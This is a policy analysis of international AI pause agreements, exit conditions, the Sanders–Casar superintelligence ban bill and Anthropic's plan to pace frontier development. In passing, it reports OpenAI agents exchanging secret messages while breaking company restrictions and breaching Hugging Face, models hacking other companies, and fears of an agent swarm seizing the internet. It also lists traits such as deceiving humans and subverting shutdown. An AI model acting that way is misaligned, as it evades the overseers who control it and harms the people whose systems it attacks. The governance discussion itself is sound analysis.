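A state's threat to resume AI development deters a rival from cheating on a pause only if the state would still have time to act on the threat. Gan (2026) models this time in *Agreements Have a Clock* and concludes that it shrinks as a pause goes on. In the paper's main example, a leading and a following country can sustain a voluntary pause for 18.9 months.

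Gan, an economist, wants to test agreements such as the one in Plan A, a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. In Plan A, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race. They pause development in 2035, when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and restart it in 2040. This five-year pause would be more than three times as long as the one in Gan's example.

### How the follower catches up

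The model measures capability on a scale from 0, where AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, where it surpasses human experts in every scientific field. The follower starts six months behind and advances in two ways:

follower's speed = own research + δ × (F − F_B)

F is the leader's capability and F_B is the follower's. The second term represents diffusion, the spread of the leader's methods to the follower, and δ is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month.

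Suppose the leader halts and the follower does not. Diffusion closes a fixed share of whatever gap remains, so it slows as the follower gets closer, and the follower has to cover the last stretch mostly through its own research. If that research has a constant speed a and the initial gap is G, the follower catches up after T months:

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

For example, if diffusion closes 13.2% of the gap each month and at first contributes 3.9 times as much as the follower's own research, T is ln(4.9)/0.132, or about 12 months. A leader only six months ahead can therefore stop for about a year. Gan's full model, in which research speeds up over time, also gives 12 months, with diffusion supplying 81% of the follower's initial progress.

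### Why either country would comply

In a mutual pause, both countries stop capability research and continue safety research. Gan gives each country the same payoffs, in arbitrary units:

- **C = 2.5** if both pause
- **B = 3.2** if it advances secretly and the other does not respond
- **R = 1.0** if both race
- **S = 0.6** if it keeps waiting while the other advances.

Without monitoring, each country does better by advancing, whatever the other does, so both race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5. Monitoring can change this. Let m be the average number of times a month that inspectors would detect a secret advance, and w the response window, which is the number of months the other country has to respond before it is too late. The chance of catching the cheat in time is 1 − e^(−mw). If the other country then restarts, both end up in a race. Complying is at least as good as cheating if:

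C ≥ e^(−mw) × B + (1 − e^(−mw)) × R

Rearranging this gives the minimum amount of monitoring:

m ≥ ln[(B − R)/(C − R)] / w = 0.383/w

A shorter window therefore requires more monitoring, and monitoring at level m lowers each country's payoff by 27m. Neither country will accept a loss greater than the 1.5 it gains from cooperating instead of racing, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or 0.0556. Both conditions hold only if the window is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months.

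At the start of the pause, the follower's window is 12 months and the countries need only 0.032 detections a month. A secret advance would then have a 68% chance of going undetected until it was too late. The follower would still have no reason to try, because the 32% chance of ending up in a race cancels out the expected gain. Cutting the chance of a successful breakout to 10% would require 0.19 detections a month, more than three times what either country would pay for.

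### Why the response window shrinks

Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months, even during the pause, because companies keep buying chips to serve customers. The capability gap stays the same, but a secret project that starts later has more chips and closes the gap faster.

| Months into the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Detections a month needed | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
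|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The catch-up time falls to 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but they would rather race, because the monitoring needed would reduce the payoff from pausing below the 1.0 they would get from racing.

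This result depends on the growth of computing power. If the agreement also froze the number of chips, which the MIRI draft would let its Council do by capping production, the follower's catch-up time would stop falling. Plan A allows much more computing power to accumulate. According to a list of suggestions for further work on *Plan A*, the researcher Tom Davidson called this "dry tinder", because countries could quickly redirect the chips to capability research if the deal broke down. One suggestion on the list is a version that limits computing power instead, which would also be easier to enforce.

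### What moves the date

Gan reran the model with different assumptions, one at a time:

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| A country needs two months to restart development | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader and gains nothing from diffusion | Never starts |
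| The leader would win 55% of the control in a race, not 50% | 10.8 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Full-speed development would take 36 months, not 18 | 19.1 |

The result depends heavily on the cost of monitoring and hardly at all on the length of full-speed development, which forecasters argue about. The figure of 27 for that cost is invented, and so are the payoffs. If the payoff from an unanswered breakout were 4.0 instead of 3.2, the countries would need a window of 12.5 months, and the agreement could not start.

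Gan also assumes that the cost of monitoring stays constant during the pause, which is probably too optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that as dangerous training needs less computing power, finding hidden facilities is the first task to become intractable. They report that hundreds of thousands to millions of AI chips already have no known owner. If monitoring became 20% more expensive each year, Gan's formula would give a limit of about 13 months instead of 18.9.

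The 18.9-month figure also depends on the assumption that a country loses its position as soon as its rival passes the frozen frontier. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that cheats from the start of a 36-month pause overtakes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the top of the capability scale first. The figure therefore applies only if a temporary lead is valuable even to a country that doesn't finish first, for example because it could use the lead for a military advantage.

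The threat to restart must also be credible. The payoffs are based on a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the simulation behind the model, the chance is 80%, and at that level the leader would rather let its rival cheat than join the race. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, so the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4. Governments that are more afraid of AI have more to gain from a pause but may find one harder to enforce.

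The leader could gain time by slowing its rival. Halving the rate of diffusion, for instance through better security at AI companies, would lengthen the initial catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months. But LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* points out that the more the United States commits to suppressing Chinese AI in the long run, the less reason China has to accept a deal. It proposes lifting restrictions on Chinese AI in exchange for mutual pacing. This might persuade China to sign, but in Gan's model it would also shorten the response window.

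### What the model can show about real governments

Gan calibrated the model by choosing some of its parameters so that it reproduces certain target figures, such as the 12-month catch-up time. Most of those targets are the AI Futures Project's judgements, and none comes from observing how governments behave. The calibration therefore makes the assumptions consistent with one another but does not test whether they are true.

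Real governments also differ from the players in the model. Inspectors can raise false alarms, officials can disagree about what they found, and opening data centres to a rival can expose military secrets, a risk the model leaves out. States can also renegotiate, which might make cooperation easier. Even when Gan's condition holds, racing remains an equilibrium, meaning neither country would gain by pausing alone, so the condition shows only that cooperation is possible.

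If computing power grows while monitoring stays the same, a secret project becomes more dangerous every month. Negotiators should plan for that trend from the start, but they have little reason to plan around month 18.9, because the date is less reliable than the trend.

### Matching the exit to the aim

An agreement that can't last indefinitely needs a planned ending. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers how China and the members of NATO might end an agreement to cap training compute, if they had signed one. Finke expects them to raise the cap in steps, and so distinguishes conditions for relaxing the agreement from conditions for ending it.

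The right condition depends on what the states are worried about. Finke doesn't assign one condition to each aim, but the examples in the paper suggest these pairings:

| Aim | Exit condition that would fit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent AI systems from escaping human control | Developers can fully explain a capable model's outputs, or prove limits on them | Many developers consider proofs intractable, and there is no agreed standard for explanations |
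| Prevent catastrophic misuse | A capable model withstands skilled attackers for a set time | A longer or more open test might break it |
| Limit economic and international disruption | Governments publish plans for job losses and for their conduct abroad | A published plan may not work |
| End the race between developers | A jointly monitored international project takes over frontier development | Any state whose membership is essential can block it |
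| Gain time to agree on the aims | A fixed date | Members may still disagree when the date arrives |

States might also wait for a period without serious AI incidents before ending the pause. This is easy to check, but someone who wanted the pause to continue could cause an incident deliberately. A few years without incidents under the cap would reveal little about the more powerful models that developers would build once the cap was lifted.

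Finke grades each type of condition on accuracy (whether it tracks the real risk), verifiability, respect for national sovereignty, and precedent. Progress in preparedness, which covers the first three rows of the table, gets the highest grade for accuracy but only a medium one for verifiability. A fixed date scores high on verifiability and precedent but low on accuracy.

Finke surveyed eight arms control and environmental agreements, counting the ozone convention and its protocol as one. None of them lists findings that would end the agreement. Most specify how long they last or how a member can leave. An AI agreement that listed such findings would therefore be new.

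### Who decides, and what if they get it wrong

States could appoint a council of AI safety experts and relax the cap when the council approves. The council would know more than most diplomats, but it might weigh the risks differently from the governments it binds. A government that cares mainly about unemployment, for example, may not accept a decision based on the risk of extinction. Finke thinks states would be less likely to sign if they had to give up control over when the cap is relaxed.

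Finke's solution is for states to agree on restrictions first and exit conditions later. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose exit conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and dangerous effects on society, which the members would then have to accept. The model is the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which states committed to research on protecting the ozone layer before they knew what to restrict. They agreed on binding limits two years later in the Montreal Protocol. Unlike the convention, Finke's agreement would impose restrictions from the first day, because AI develops much faster than ozone depletion.

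If the members could not agree on conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The restrictions would therefore lapse unless the members agreed to keep them. This is a serious weakness, because a state that wanted to resume development could reject every proposed condition and wait. If the restrictions continued by default, a state that wanted a permanent ban could use the same tactic.

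States might also relax the cap too early. Finke describes a test in which attackers spent 3,000 hours trying to make a protected model produce harmful content. None succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the test to the public, several people succeeded within five days. A state that had raised the cap after the first test would have acted on a false result. Raising the cap in small steps limits the damage, but lowering it again would not remove the models trained in the meantime.

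Finke would also let a state withdraw with four months' notice if extraordinary events threatened it. The period is based on the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far, so members should have time to respond if an outsider starts building one. But four months would be too long to wait if a member cheated. If a country had to wait that long before restarting, Gan's formula suggests that cooperation would hold only until about month 4. The agreement would need a separate rule allowing an immediate restart after a proven violation.

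### Fixed dates against conditions

Critics object that a pause without an exit condition is a permanent ban. For a treaty, this is nearly true in law. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which a treaty with no provision for ending or leaving it generally continues until all its members agree to end it, so one state could keep the pause in force for ever. A fundamental change of circumstances can release members in rare cases, and Finke thinks this might apply if an outsider had a realistic chance of overtaking them.

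A condition that nobody can meet has much the same effect. The AI policy writer Dean Ball objected to the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence on related grounds. Ball would have stayed silent if it had called for never building superintelligence, but did not understand how existing research could continue under a ban that lasted until someone proved superintelligence safe. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, Mowshowitz supports the statement but agrees that nobody can prove such a system safe, and thinks developers should instead reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Acceptable risk is a better basis for an exit condition, as long as the agreement specifies the level.

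A fixed end date avoids a permanent ban, but Finke warns that developers who are confident the agreement will not be renewed can spend the pause preparing to expand as soon as it ends. In Gan's model, computing power quadruples during a one-year pause. A company that then gave capability research the same share of its chips as before would make progress about twice as fast. An agreement with a fixed end date would therefore have to limit chip production or release the extra computing power gradually.

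However, a fixed date makes secret cheating less attractive towards the end. If the scheduled restart is five months away and a follower needs six months to catch up, it cannot overtake the leader before the pause ends. In Gan's main example, a pause of up to about 25 months would reach this stage before cooperation failed. This protection disappears if governments expect to renew the pause, because the restart is then no longer close.

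In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan shows why states cannot easily promise both a date and a level of safety. A deadline leaves the risk uncertain, while a limit on risk leaves the length of the delay uncertain. In the paper's example, the deadline allows 30 months, and safety research would need at least 17.2 months to make the final model safe enough. If the research turned out to be half as productive as assumed, it would need more than 34 months, and the states would have to break either the deadline or the risk limit.

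Scher and colleagues accept that a halt might last decades. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues for trying to end the pause within a decade or two. It warns that arms control agreements tend to collapse, that a state might use hidden chips to develop dangerous AI, and that training will eventually become too cheap to monitor. These are good reasons to set a deadline for governments to review the pause, but they do not show that resuming development will be safe by then.

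States could combine the two approaches by setting fixed review dates and letting the cap rise slightly if they cannot agree. A state that blocked agreement would then gain much less than it would if the pause expired completely, and no single state could make the pause permanent. The increases would still carry some risk, and states would have to decide how large to make them before knowing how quickly safety research would progress.

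## The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493 in the Senate). It would permanently ban superintelligence in the United States and pause other advanced AI development while a new Department of Artificial Intelligence wrote safety rules. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence. If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

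### What the bill would forbid

Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the bill defines superintelligence as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. An earlier summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, set a lower performance threshold. It included systems that match human performance across a broad range of tasks, and systems that someone could easily modify to do so.

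The bill would separately ban any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Del Schlangen, who criticised the bill in Reason in November, writes that this means one that "could lead to" superintelligence, and that the bill lists six. They include the "capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and the ability to get round restrictions and hack into computers. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) mentions three more: helping people design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions. The sponsors' first announcement, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, also gave subverting shutdown commands as an example of an ability the bill would ban.

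Any one such characteristic would make a system illegal. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy it, even inside the company that built it. The ban could therefore apply to investors and to anyone who had downloaded a banned model's weights.

The pause applies to "advanced AI", which the sponsors' section-by-section summary defines as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations, the same figure the EU uses. Stan reports that the pause would start immediately and end when the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before releasing a system to the public.

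Individuals who broke these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years. Companies would face dissolution, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty. Dissolving a company does not remove its models, and creditors who took over the weights might themselves possess a banned system. The sponsors want the department to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence, but Barnett considers verifying that weights have been deleted an unsolved problem.

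### Applying the definitions to current models

OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios reported that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI roughly equal to humans at most intellectual work. If it did qualify, it would probably have been illegal under the sponsors' first summary. The later definition would cover it only if it also beat humans in most domains.

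Whether a model counts as superintelligent depends on which humans the department compares it with. Suppose examiners divide cognitive work into ten domains, and a model outscores the typical adult in eight of them but leading specialists in only four. The model is superintelligent, and therefore illegal, only if the department compares it with typical adults. The examiners could also change the result by counting programming as one domain or as five. Current models are strong enough at mathematics and programming for these choices to matter.

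The second part of the definition is close to the one in MIRI's draft treaty and just as hard to test. The treaty relies on compute limits instead, while Sanders and Casar rely more on precursor characteristics, which evaluators can at least observe. The table shows how five of these characteristics might apply to models in use in late 2026.

| Characteristic | Why it might cover current models | What someone would have to define |
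|---|---|---|
| Automating or greatly accelerating AI research | AI companies use their models to write code and run experiments | How much acceleration is "great", and compared with what |
| Getting round restrictions to hack into computers | OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta have acknowledged that their models broke into other companies' systems | Whether security testing with the owner's permission counts |
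| Helping to design weapons | The sponsors say people have used AI to create new viruses | Whether the help must be useful to a novice or to an expert, and how much it must add to published information |
| Deceiving humans | The sponsors say over 1,000 OpenAI agents exchanged secret messages while breaking the company's restrictions | Whether deception on request, such as bluffing in a game, counts |
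| Modifying its own functions | Some AI agents can rewrite their own stored instructions and tools | Whether the system must be able to change its own weights |

The ban on precursors covers any system with a precursor trait, regardless of how much compute its developer used. Read literally, it could make it a crime for a student to download a small model that can bluff at poker. A court might avoid that result by deciding that a trait counts only if it "could lead to" superintelligence in that particular system. But this test would be hard to apply to general-purpose models, since almost any improvement in their reasoning could eventually lead to superintelligence.

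The pause alone would let companies keep selling models they have already trained, but the precursor ban might force them to withdraw many of these. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI systems, and he was enthusiastic about possible medical breakthroughs. A narrow system that reads medical scans would probably stay legal, but a general-purpose assistant that a hospital uses to analyse data might not, because it can also write code for AI research.

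### Schlangen's objections

Schlangen's main argument is that, by the sponsors' own account, the bill would outlaw models that leading companies have already built. When the sponsors introduced the bill, they said that today's models "can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers" and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors. Schlangen accepts that people could debate whether AI has "greatly" accelerated research at Anthropic, where METR, a nonprofit evaluator, estimated that models were improving about twice as fast as before. But the bill does not qualify "automate" in that way.

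This is a serious problem for anyone who expects the bill to affect only future systems. A defence lawyer could argue that automating "the process" of AI research means doing all of it, from choosing a question to training the next model, and that current models still need people for some of this. Courts also give more weight to a law's text than to its sponsors' press releases. But a company that kept operating on that reading would risk its existence if a court disagreed.

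Schlangen also points out that the bill uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only once and doesn't define it. This omission does limited damage because the ban on automating AI research already covers the main concern. A model's ability to automate the research would be enough for the ban to apply, without proof that the model was improving itself in a repeating cycle.

Schlangen also objects that the bill appears to punish what systems could do, whether or not they have caused harm. Criminal law often does this with things that are dangerous enough, such as nerve gas, which is illegal to possess without permission even if nobody gets hurt. The sponsors compare their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. The comparison justifies acting before a catastrophe, but inspectors can identify plutonium with instruments, and two laboratories will get the same answer,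 whereas a model's ability to automate research depends on the tools it has, how long it may work and how hard the testers try. A model could even become illegal after its release because a customer found a better way to use it.

Finally, Schlangen objects that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. In American criminal law, people are generally reckless if they know about a serious risk and ignore it without a good reason. If the bill covered only intentional violations, an executive could avoid criminal liability by never asking what a model can do. Recklessness is therefore a reasonable standard for this kind of ban, as long as people can tell which capabilities are dangerous.

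The act could also discourage companies from testing their models thoroughly and publishing the results. Suppose a company finds that its model speeds up AI research by 40% and publishes the result. Prosecutors could use the report to show that executives knew the risk. A rival that ran weaker tests would leave less evidence. Congress could reduce this incentive by requiring a standard set of tests and protecting companies that promptly report a bad result and stop using the model.

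### The case for a broad ban

Sanders and Casar may well have meant to catch today's models. Casar said in the September announcement that Congress should immediately ban AI systems "too powerful to control", and that companies had already built models that nobody could properly control. The announcement cites the OpenAI agents, whose actions the company took nearly two weeks to discover. If current models are too dangerous, the fact that the bill would outlaw them is hardly an objection to it.

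The sponsors also argue that they are holding companies to their own promises. They quote Meta and OpenAI saying in 2025 that they would stop development if their systems became too dangerous to operate without adequate safeguards. Anthropic made a similar commitment in 2023. The sponsors say none of the three has taken meaningful steps to honour these promises. Casar added that companies' voluntary commitments, based on their own tolerance for risk, do not replace regulation in any other industry.

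Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, supported the bill in statements reported by ABC News' *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI* (2026). Scholz, who said he was not speaking for his employer, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome if AI development continued on its current course.

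Banning current models seems to conflict with the sponsors' plan to let companies resume advanced development under charters. General-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 operations are usually good at programming, which usually lets them speed up AI research. If that ability makes a model illegal, few companies would have much use for a charter. Under the sponsors' first summary, the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, which might let some models return to the market. Removing a model's ability to disobey a shutdown command sounds feasible in principle, but it would be much harder to remove its ability to help with AI research while keeping its ability to write other software, because the skills overlap almost completely.

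### What Congress can leave to a department

Defenders of the bill can reply that criminal laws often use broad terms and that an expert department, advised by a board of scientists, would fill in the details. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, makes agreements "in restraint of trade" a crime punishable by up to ten years in prison, and courts have spent more than a century working out what the phrase means. Prosecutors mostly bring criminal cases over obvious violations, such as price-fixing. The Sanders–Casar bill would have obvious cases too, such as a model that designs, trains and tests its successor without human help. But it is unclear whether the bill would cover the most widely used models.

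American courts can strike down a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for offenders with past convictions for crimes that posed a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The bill's phrase "could lead to" superintelligence is open to a similar challenge, since judges must estimate a possibility in both cases. The precedent is imperfect because judges applying the clause had to imagine a typical version of a crime, while a court applying the bill could examine a real AI system. A requirement to prove recklessness would also help the government defend the law, because it would protect people who make honest mistakes.

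Congress can let an agency decide some of what is criminal. Under US drug law, the Attorney General can temporarily ban a new substance by order, and the Supreme Court upheld that power in *Touby v. United States* (1991). But that order comes before any crime, so a chemist can check whether a substance is banned. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, the prohibitions would take effect before the department explained them, and for months developers would have no department to ask whether a model was legal.

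The compute threshold could work during those months. Engineers can estimate whether a planned training run will reach 10^25 operations, and Congress could copy the European Commission's rules on what to count. Congress would also have to specify whether a company may continue post-training a model that already exceeded the threshold when the law took effect. If the statute included those details, criminal penalties from the first day would be fair.

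The precursor characteristics need more work before they become grounds for prison sentences. Congress could first let the department order a company to stop using a named model, and make it a crime to disobey. The company would then know exactly what it had to do. General criminal penalties could follow once the department had published its tests. The department would need enough staff to issue the first orders quickly, so Congress might have to lend it experts from existing agencies.

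An earlier Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would leave the permanent rules to Congress. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in 2025. Developers of advanced AI would have to submit their systems to the Energy Department for testing and approval before deployment (Reason, 2025). The bill's text on congress.wiki gives the department 360 days to send Congress a detailed recommendation for a permanent framework, and calls for proposals to prevent or manage superintelligence. Legislators could use test results when writing the final definitions, but they might wait about a year for the recommendation, which is a long delay if the sponsors are right about the danger.

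### A temporary pause or a permanent ban

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of AI companies, opposed the proposal on the day Sanders announced it. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he argues that a permanent ban by one country on all research into superhuman AI is too broad and would certainly leave the United States behind. Marcus does support some regulation. He told the Senate in 2023 that the country needed an AI agency, and he thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for several years.

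Marcus also calls the proposal naive about the difficulty of benchmarking, or measuring what AI can do with standard tests, and warns that it would let authoritarians "play games with the rules". He doesn't explain how, but a vague definition could let a government prosecute companies it disliked and spare its allies. His complaint that the proposal concentrates on hypothetical risks at the expense of current ones is weaker, because the precursor list includes hacking, which has already happened.

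The worry about falling behind China applies to the pause as well as the ban. Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company would need about six months to catch up, and a new department would probably need longer than that to hire staff and write rules. The bill directs the government to seek international agreements, but the pause wouldn't depend on them. Supporters of the pause have to argue either that a Chinese lead would be less dangerous than continued American development, or that the pause would make China more willing to negotiate.

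The pause could also end for the wrong reasons. A president who opposed AI development could prolong it by leaving posts in the department empty, while one who favoured development could end it by filling the posts quickly and approving minimal rules. The second possibility is realistic, since Donald Trump said in the week of the bill's introduction that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". Finke distinguishes exit conditions that track danger from those that are merely easy to check. A fully staffed department is easy to check, but it is not evidence that AI is safe or that the rules are good.

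Developers could keep training models just below the threshold, as long as the models had no precursor characteristics. Algorithmic progress would make those models steadily more capable, so a long pause would require lowering the threshold over time.

As an alternative, Marcus recommends wording by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute. It would let companies keep developing narrow tools, as well as systems well below the frontier in programming, hacking and autonomy. Companies could build more powerful systems only after showing an independent authority, "with high assurance", that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. Marcus likes this because it gives companies a standard to meet, whereas only another act of Congress could undo a permanent ban.

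Aguirre's terms, such as "sufficient" and "well below the frontier", are about as vague as the bill's. But vagueness does less harm in a licensing system, because a company that is unsure can apply and wait for an answer before it trains anything. The authority would still have to say what evidence it would accept.

The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, also did not endorse the bill. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, credited the sponsors with taking superintelligence seriously but wanted "a more measured approach".

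### A narrower bill on recursive self-improvement

In November, Casar suggested a smaller first step. He posted "Ban RSI" (short for recursive self-improvement) on X, then told the podcast *Machine Gods* that a "skinny bill" on the subject should be a priority in the new Congress and might attract Republican support. He said the ban would last until people had better control of the situation, which would make it a pause with an exit condition. Asked how the ban would work, he pointed to the larger bill, which doesn't define recursive self-improvement.

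A narrower bill would avoid the arguments about deception and human-level intelligence. But it would need to define AI research much more carefully, because nearly every AI company now uses AI to write software. Congress would have to decide whether fixing a bug in training code counts, or only work such as inventing methods and choosing experiments. It would also have to decide whether the rule covers all AI research or only research on general-purpose models. A university that uses a chatbot to improve its weather forecasting model is automating AI research in some sense but is unlikely to lose control of the result.

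The bill would then need a measure of automation. The share of work that AI does is one candidate, and the resulting increase in speed is another. They can point in opposite directions. If AI does a share p of the work s times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed, research speeds up by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

A limit on the share of research work that AI automates would not reliably limit the speed of research. If AI does 80% of the work five times as fast, research goes about 2.8 times as fast, but a rule against automating more than 90% of the work would allow it. If AI does 95% of the work only 1.2 times as fast, research goes about 1.2 times as fast, and the same rule would forbid it. Speed is closer to what worries Casar, but it is harder to measure, because money, extra chips and better staff also make research faster, and nobody knows exactly how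 fast a company would have progressed without AI.

Congress would also have to define "recursive." One model helping to build another becomes a cycle only when the new model helps build the next one, and Congress would have to decide how many rounds to allow and how much human approval would break the cycle. If a manager approves each new training run after reading an AI-written summary, a company could call the process supervised even though people understand little of what the AI systems did. The bill could require people to review the code and experiments themselves, but this would slow ordinary research.

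Inspectors would need access to companies' internal records to enforce the Act. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D*, from the Institute for Progress think tank, proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop verification technology, including test facilities and a fully verifiable data centre. It also recommends that CAISI, the federal government's AI testing centre, write guidelines for managing rapid gains in capability. Congress could use those guidelines to define the "better control" that would end the ban. If Congress passed the ban before the verification technology was ready, enforcement would have to rely mainly on company reports, inspections and whistleblowers.

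## Anthropic's plan to slow frontier development

Casar wants to ban recursive self-improvement until people can control it better. Dario Amodei, whose company, Anthropic, would be subject to the ban, would let it continue but limit its speed. He set out his plan in two essays in September and November 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls halting AI development "infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and because he thinks companies can build it safely if they take enough care.

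In the September essay, Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that progress had become drastically faster since about the summer, because AI was increasingly able to help build its successors. The second was the Hugging Face breach by OpenAI's agents. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If slowing down added "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, he thought researchers could use that time to make a disaster much less likely.

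### The three steps of September

The plan relies on embedded evaluators for verification. Each frontier company would admit a team of them to check that it kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine how it trains models as well as the finished products. Huamani reports that they would have offices, access badges and company laptops. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that they would see what Anthropic's own risk-assessment teams see and could publish without the company's editorial control.

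Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for other companies. In October, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR had employee-like access. Anthropic could not veto their reports but could require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators would have less access and weaker rights to publish.

Amodei's next step is for frontier companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". His outline specifies neither the permitted rate nor a unit for measuring it, though OpenAI has since proposed a unit based on pretraining loss. Anthropic cannot take this step alone, but Huamani reports that OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, promised to support shared international approaches to deciding when companies should slow down or halt, even if this slows progress in their models.

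The last step is for the United States and other democracies to seek agreements with authoritarian governments, above all China. Nolan reports that Amodei would start with agreements in everyone's interest, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He acknowledges that compliance will be difficult to verify. The White House has since taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop an accident from turning into a conflict, but it wouldn't limit AI development in either country.

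Amodei also wants to keep restricting chip exports to China while negotiating with it. That may preserve the American lead, but it gives China less reason to cooperate. LawAI made the same argument about long-term attempts to suppress Chinese AI. Amodei's steps don't have to happen in order, so companies could bring in evaluators and adopt common standards even if talks with China failed.

### Why rivals can't simply agree to slow down

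Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between companies are "legally challenging" and will need government support. The obstacle is antitrust law, because under the Sherman Act, American courts usually treat a deal between competitors to limit output as harshly as one to fix prices.

If three AI companies agreed not to release new models for six months, customers would have to keep paying for older ones, while each company would be safe from being overtaken and would save the cost of competing. The agreement would have the same effects as a cartel, even if the companies' only motive was safety.

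Two American antitrust cases show the danger. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the major carmakers, accusing them of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. An agreement to slow down a technology can lead to a lawsuit even if nobody discusses prices. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected that defence, reasoning that Congress must decide whether competition is too dangerous in a particular industry.

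Companies still have several legal options. Each can slow down on its own, as Anthropic has. They can lobby together for a law that slows all of them, since the courts protect joint petitions to the government. They can probably also develop shared safety tests, as long as nobody uses the tests to disguise an agreement to limit output. A binding limit on pace would require the government to impose it or Congress to exempt the companies' agreement from antitrust law.

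Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Their suspicion is reasonable, because companies that meet to discuss release dates could easily move on to prices or salaries. But the legal problem is real, and a narrow exemption could reduce the risk of abuse. Such an exemption might cover only limits that a government agency had approved, require an official at every meeting and expire after a year or two. A law that set the pace directly would be safer, since the companies would have nothing to negotiate with one another.

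### The five principles of November

Amodei turned to legislation in his second essay. He had already argued in June for government powers over dangerous models (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, summarises the five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier. The table lists them alongside the definitions a law would need and what Anthropic has done so far.

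| Principle | What the law would require | What legislators would have to define | What Anthropic has done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclosure of serious incidents | How much risk is too much | Published risk reports |
| Testing and auditing | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, who could block releases and internal training | Which tests, and which results justify a block | Let METR assess it, without power to block anything |
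| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with employee-like access | Who pays them, and what they may publish | Admitted METR staff |
| Speed limit | A wait of 60 to 90 days before a significantly more capable model may help improve the next one | What "significantly" means, and which research counts | Adopted a 14-day wait |
| Pacing the frontier | No training or deployment above set capability levels without matching gains in safety and security | How to measure both kinds of gain | Delayed one training run and paused general releases |

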